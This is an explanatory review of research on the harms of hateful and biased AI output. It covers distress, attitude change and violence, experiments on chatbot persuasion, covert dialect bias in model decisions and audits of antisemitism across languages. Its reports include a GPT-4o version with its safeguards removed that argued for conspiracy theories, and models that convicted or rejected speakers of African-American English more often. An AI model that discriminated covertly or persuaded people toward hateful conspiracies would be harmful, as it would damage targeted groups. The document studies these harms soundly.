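Hateful output can distress members of a targeted group and drive them out of public discussion. It can also turn other readers against the group or encourage someone to attack its members. A biased model can do harm without producing hateful text, by treating people from some groups worse when it helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Each of these harms needs its own evidence, because a text that upsets its targets may not change anyone else's mind. Nearly all the causal evidence on distress, attitudes and violence concerns hateful text written by people rather than models.

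### Distress and withdrawal

Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025) bring much of the older research together in *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a review of 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021. They express each effect as a standardised difference between people who saw hateful material and people who didn't:

$$d=\frac{\bar X_{\text{exposed}}-\bar X_{\text{control}}}{S},$$

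where each $\bar X$ is a group's average score and $S$ is the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

In two experiments with a total of 187 participants, exposure to hate raised depressive symptoms by 1.1 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average exposed participant had more symptoms than about 87% of the control group. Two small experiments aren't enough to establish such a large effect. Five correlational studies found a much weaker link, of 0.27, and they can't show whether hate made people unhappy or unhappy people came across more of it. A higher symptom score also isn't a diagnosis of depression.

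Trust between Muslims and non-Muslims fell by 0.31 standard deviations in two experiments by the same researcher. Three other experiments found no clear effect on how much discrimination minority members perceived. The people exposed to hate belonged to a clearly identified minority in only 10 of the review's 55 studies, so most of this research isn't about targeted people. The review also excluded studies of direct victimisation, so its results don't cover a chatbot that insults its own user.

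Withdrawal is not among the outcomes the review pooled. The best causal evidence on it is indirect and comes from Germany, where a law known as the NetzDG introduced fines of up to €50 million for large social networks that fail to remove hateful posts promptly. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared web traffic before and after the law. They estimated

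$$(\Delta_{\text{covered}}-\Delta_{\text{other}})_{\text{Germany}}-(\Delta_{\text{covered}}-\Delta_{\text{other}})_{\text{abroad}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in a group of platforms' unique users. The subtraction removes trends that affected all platforms in Germany, or the same platforms everywhere. What remained was an 8.1% rise in users of the platforms the law covered.

This fits the idea that hate had been keeping some people away, but traffic data don't show who the new users were or whether any belonged to the groups under attack. It is also compatible with the experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, because a calmer site may attract more people who each stay for less time.

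### Changed attitudes among other readers

Eight experiments with 1,803 participants tested whether exposure to hate makes people more negative about the group it attacks. The pooled effect was 0.41 standard deviations, meaning the average exposed participant was more negative than about 66% of the control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.824, so the average effect is only just distinguishable from zero.

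The experiments also disagreed widely. Madriaza and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new, similar experiment could lie anywhere from −1.05 to 1.88. An effect at the low end would mean that the hateful material greatly improved people's opinion of its target, while one at the high end would mean that it greatly damaged that opinion. A backlash against the hate is plausible, because in one small experiment people who saw hate became less willing to discriminate.

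The quality of the research is another reason for caution. Only eight of the 22 randomised experiments in the review had clearly randomised correctly. The review also reports that a single exposure lowered support for free expression by 5.5 standard deviations. That figure looks wrong, because the two groups' answers would barely have overlapped, which is hard to believe of any political opinion. Coverage of the targeted groups is also uneven, with twelve studies using anti-Muslim material and only two using material about LGBTQ people.

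The effect of hate speech is probably real but modest on average, and it varies a lot between texts and audiences. Text that isn't openly hateful can also damage relations between groups. In a survey experiment with 3,075 participants, Mjelva, Schutte and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hate Speech*, found that online rumours easily stoked tension in a divided society. A chatbot could have the same effect by inventing a crime and blaming it on a minority, even in civil language.

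### Encouragement of violence

Researchers can't ethically run an experiment to see whether hateful text leads to assaults, so they look for chance events that exposed some places to more online hate than others.

Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, used a festival. Some of Twitter's early adopters joined around South by Southwest, held in Texas in 2007, and counties with more connections to them ended up with more Twitter users. If those connections had nothing else to do with later hostility to Muslims, they act like a lottery that gave some counties more Twitter. In its simplest form, the estimate is

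$$\text{effect}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,X)},$$

where $Z$ is the county's connection to the festival, $X$ its Twitter use and $Y$ the change in anti-Muslim hate crime. Only the part of Twitter use that goes back to the festival counts.

After the 2016 presidential primaries, hate crimes against Muslims rose more in counties with higher Twitter use. In *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original analysis and confirmed a 32% rise for each standard deviation of Twitter use. The relationship was weaker when they gave populous counties more weight, and stronger in urban areas.

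The 32% is an effect of using Twitter, which includes much besides reading hate. The timing of Donald Trump's tweets about Muslims is more closely tied to content, and it predicted xenophobic tweets by his followers and hate crimes over the following days. But cable news also mentioned Muslims more after those tweets, so some of the effect may have come through television.

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* found that anti-refugee posts on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, predicted attacks on refugees in Germany, especially in towns with more social media use. The relationship weakened during internet outages. This suggests that the posts contributed to the attacks, because local hostility could produce both but wouldn't fade just because the internet went down.

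Germany's NetzDG law reduced the amount of hate online, which allows a test in the opposite direction. After it took effect, towns with one standard deviation more AfD Facebook followers per head had 1% fewer anti-refugee incidents than they would otherwise have had. Jiménez Durán and colleagues also compared Germany with a weighted mix of other countries whose hate crime had followed the same trend before the law, and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year. The reduction was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. Attitudes to refugees did not improve, even among AfD supporters.

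So the law seems to have worked partly by making it harder for attackers to find one another and organise. Bots can write calls to violence but can't take part in an attack, so if social networks lead to violence mainly by bringing violent people together, extra machine text should add less danger than the same amount of text from real users. It could still add danger by persuading someone who acts alone, or by making a small group of extremists feel that many others support them.

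*Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) suggests using language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. This would reduce toxicity and distort debate less than removal does. But softening might not reproduce the law's effect on violence, because a politely worded invitation to gather outside a refugee shelter brings people together as effectively as an abusive one.

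The older research is less conclusive. In the review by Madriaza and colleagues, people who had seen more hate reported behaving more violently, with an effect of 0.47 across two surveys, but this may be because violent people seek out hateful material. Two other studies found no link between the amount of online hate coming from an area and hate crimes there. Those results don't refute the German and American findings, since a post written in one town may have most of its readers elsewhere.

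### What changes when a machine writes the text

No published experiment appears to have shown machine-written hate to members of a targeted group and measured their distress, or shown it to other people and measured their behaviour or their attitudes to the group. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of how social scientists use language models, describes a study by Bär and colleagues that generated hate speech to test how offensive people found it, but such ratings measure opinions of the text rather than the harm it does.

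In a persuasion experiment reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory in conversation with each participant. The main experiment used a version of the model with its safeguards removed, but the standard version gave similar results in a separate test. The model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, with no significant difference between the two effects. Both effects also extended to conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't mentioned. However, belief fell by 40 points or more in 16% of participants when the model argued against the theory, and rose by that much in 7% when it argued in favour.

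Those conversations were about subjects such as chemtrails, the supposed secret spraying of chemicals from aircraft, not hatred of any group. But many antisemitic beliefs are conspiracy theories too, and a language model can at least reduce belief in them. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory and had some of them discuss it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it. Belief fell by 16%, according to The Jerusalem Post, and favourability towards Jews rose by 25% among participants who had viewed them unfavourably.

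Together, the two experiments make it plausible that a chatbot arguing for an antisemitic theory would increase both belief in it and dislike of Jews. This is an inference, and the dislike might not follow. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) found that some conversations with a chatbot increased support for refugees, but none changed general perceptions of them. The study had 554 people in Britain talk to a chatbot in one of several ways. Playing a refugee in a story raised support for helping refugees by 9.7 percentage points more than small talk with a chatbot did, and support for related policies by 5.7 points. Factual corrections had no significant effect.

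The pattern was similar in a repeat with 250 people in Kenya, where role-play raised support by 12.6 points. In a third experiment, which followed people for two weeks, the effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant. People also role-play with hateful characters on companion apps. It is unknown whether role-play increases contempt as effectively as it increases sympathy, and users who choose a Hitler character differ from survey volunteers.

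The case for applying research on human-written hate to machine-written text is strongest when readers don't know a machine wrote it. Readers often can't tell, as ToxiGen's annotators showed. A woman who reads a post calling her religion a disease, and believes a neighbour may have written it, has the same reason to be afraid even if a machine wrote it.

Labeling hateful text as AI-generated could weaken its effect, because a program feels no contempt for the reader and can't attack them in person. *Recalibrating the Compass* cites a finding that expressions of empathy made people feel less understood once they learned that AI had written them. Hostility might also have less effect once people know its source. However, *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) found no significant difference in people's responses when a label credited an artist instead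 of AI. That experiment used pictures rather than text, and its clearest result was that varied images of people reduced bias. An AI label could also make hateful text more persuasive to readers who think computers are impartial.

It is harder to judge how harm grows with the number of hateful posts. Ten won't do ten times the harm of one, and Madriaza and colleagues cite research in which people who often saw hate became desensitised and stepped in less to defend its targets. Frequent exposure might therefore make each post less shocking but leave targets with fewer defenders. The review also found that hateful comments tend to attract more hateful comments, with an effect of 0.51 across two studies. If the earlier comments cause the later ones, bots could multiply hate by provoking people to write it. Neither study ruled out other explanations, such as a news event that made everyone angrier.

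Fluency matters mainly because a chatbot can answer objections, which a leaflet can't. But not every kind of conversation clearly works better than a leaflet. When Bashardoust and colleagues compared conversations with a written flyer, role-play raised support for refugees by 7.5 points more than the flyer did, while conversations based on empathy and self-reflection had no clear advantage.

Machine-written replies can also fail to persuade people in real disputes. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024), a field experiment with 2,664 users of X, found that replies a language model had tailored to hateful posts may backfire. People who agree to discuss their beliefs for a study may be easier to persuade than people in the middle of an argument.

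### Covert bias in decisions

A model can speak respectfully of a group and still treat its members worse. The best-known demonstration is by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two accents. The models read pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African-American English and one in Standard American English, and the prompt never mentioned race. For each adjective $x$, the researchers measured how much more strongly a model associated it with the first dialect:

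$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x\mid t_i^{\text{African-American}})}{p(x\mid t_i^{\text{Standard}})},$$

where $t_i$ is one version of text $i$. A positive score means that the model thought the word fitted speakers of African-American English better.

The adjectives the models most strongly associated with speakers of African-American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in people. Yet when the prompt named Black people openly, the newest models gave mostly positive descriptions. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African-American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When sentencing an imaginary murderer, they chose death over life imprisonment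 in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African-American English and 22.8% for speakers of Standard American English.

No court decides guilt from one remark, and a model with a full case file might give dialect much less weight. The experiment shows that the bias exists and can affect a decision, but not how often it changes real decisions.

Post-training can reduce a model's overt hostility without reducing its covert bias, because it mostly penalizes what a human rater can see. A rater who reads an insult about Black people will mark it down, and the model learns to be careful when a prompt names the group. But suppose a model recommends an interview for 46% of applicants who write in Standard American English and 40% of equally good applicants who write in African-American English. Each refusal is courteous and gives a reason, so a rater who reads them one at a time would find nothing wrong.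 A toxicity classifier would also score every reply near zero. The bias appears only when someone compares many replies to matched applicants.

Training on human feedback may hide the problem. Hofmann and colleagues found that it reduced overt stereotypes but left covert ones in place, and that larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. An operator can also use a system prompt to make a model openly hostile without changing its learned associations with dialect. A company is unlikely to let a chatbot like GPT-4chan screen job applicants but may well use a polite one, so this harm has more to do with mainstream models than with notorious ones.

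The newest model in that experiment was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Later evidence is less directly about decisions such as hiring or sentencing. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested in 2025 often scored White Mainstream English higher than African-American English, which suggests that post-training can reinforce a bias against the dialect as well as fail to remove it. The size of the effect on hiring or sentencing in the leading models of 2026 is less certain.

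### Jewish characters without the label

An Israeli study looked for covert stereotypes about Jews in a similar way (reported in Jeffay, 2026, *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*). Gal Gutman of the Hebrew University and Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University had ChatGPT list 126 typically Jewish names and 126 non-Jewish ones, then write a 100-word biography for each. They removed the names and every reference to religion, then had a different model rate the characters.

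The characters who had begun with Jewish names came across as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive than the others, and as less warm and likeable. When Gutman and Gilead asked for fictional characters with similar personalities, they got Hannibal Lecter and Michael Corleone for the Jewish profiles, and Charlie Brown and Marge Simpson for the others. People in the United States judged the same biographies and their results matched the model's, which shows that the stereotype was in the biographies themselves and not just in the model that rated them.

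The clever, cold manipulator is an old antisemitic stereotype, and someone who reads many of these biographies could absorb it without noticing, even if none contains a hateful sentence and some of the traits are compliments. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek and Mistral, so its results may not hold for the newest chatbots.

### Audits by group and language

The most detailed recent audits of mainstream chatbots focus on Jews, largely because the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) keeps running them. The ADL held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025 for its AI Index, according to JNS. Jewish Journal reports that Claude scored about 80 out of 100 for recognising and responding to antisemitism and extremism, well ahead of the other five models, and that Grok came last.

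An earlier ADL audit, *Generating Hate*, ranked the models differently. It asked each of four models 8,600 times how far it agreed with various statements, and found the most bias overall in Meta's Llama. GPT and Claude showed the most bias against Israel. The agreement a model states may differ from what it writes when a user asks an ordinary question. Hostility to a state also isn't hate speech under the UN's definition, although it can disguise hostility to Jews.

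The ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 were all less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English. In March 2026, researchers asked each model eight questions about antisemitism and the Iran war, ten times each in both languages. When one question described American behaviour with an insulting adjective derived from the word for "Jew", Gemini called the word antisemitic in its English answers but mostly discussed national interests and strategy in its Persian ones. Asked whether Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok firmly denied it in English but said in Persian that he wasn't one "in the strictest sense".

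The audit has no numerical score. Researchers translated the Persian answers with another Gemini model, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them, so the translation may account for some of the softer wording. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to suggest themes and then read the answers themselves. The ADL reports 800 responses, but eight questions put to four models in two languages, ten times each, make 640.

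Translation can't explain some of the differences. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none, and several models' Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical after it had begun. These failures show a lack of knowledge rather than hatred, but they leave a Persian speaker who has come across a conspiracy theory with less to check it against. The ADL suggests that Persian training text repeats such ideas more often than it challenges them. This explanation is reasonable, but the audit didn't test it.

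Evidence on Muslims, Black people, LGBT people and women is more scattered, and much of it comes from tests that cover many groups at once. Hasan and Biswas included all four in their test of 21 open-weight models, but harmful replies were so rare that differences between groups were mostly tiny. For Black people, the dialect experiment is more informative than a count of insults.

In a broader test of moderation systems, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes built 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", the name of a group or a slur for it, and a hateful phrase. Some sentences also called for excluding or harming the group. The researchers used every combination so they could change the group while keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

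| Test | Who ran it | Groups | How they scored it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Index | ADL | Jews, plus extremist content in general | Marks out of 100 |
| *Generating Hate* | ADL | Jews, plus attitudes to Israel | The models' agreement with statements |
| *Lost in Translation* | ADL | Jews, in English and Persian | Researchers' own reading, with no score |
| Biographies | Gutman and Gilead | Jews | Ratings by another model and by people |
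| ToxiGen prompts | Hasan and Biswas | 13 groups, including Muslims, Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women | Two model judges |
| Moderation systems | Fasching and Lelkes | 125 groups, by race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and more | Comparison of seven systems' verdicts |

The seven moderation systems classified the same material inconsistently, so a group's protection from hateful posts, whether written by a person or a machine, can depend on which system a website uses. The systems can also silence members of the group by wrongly flagging their harmless speech as abuse.
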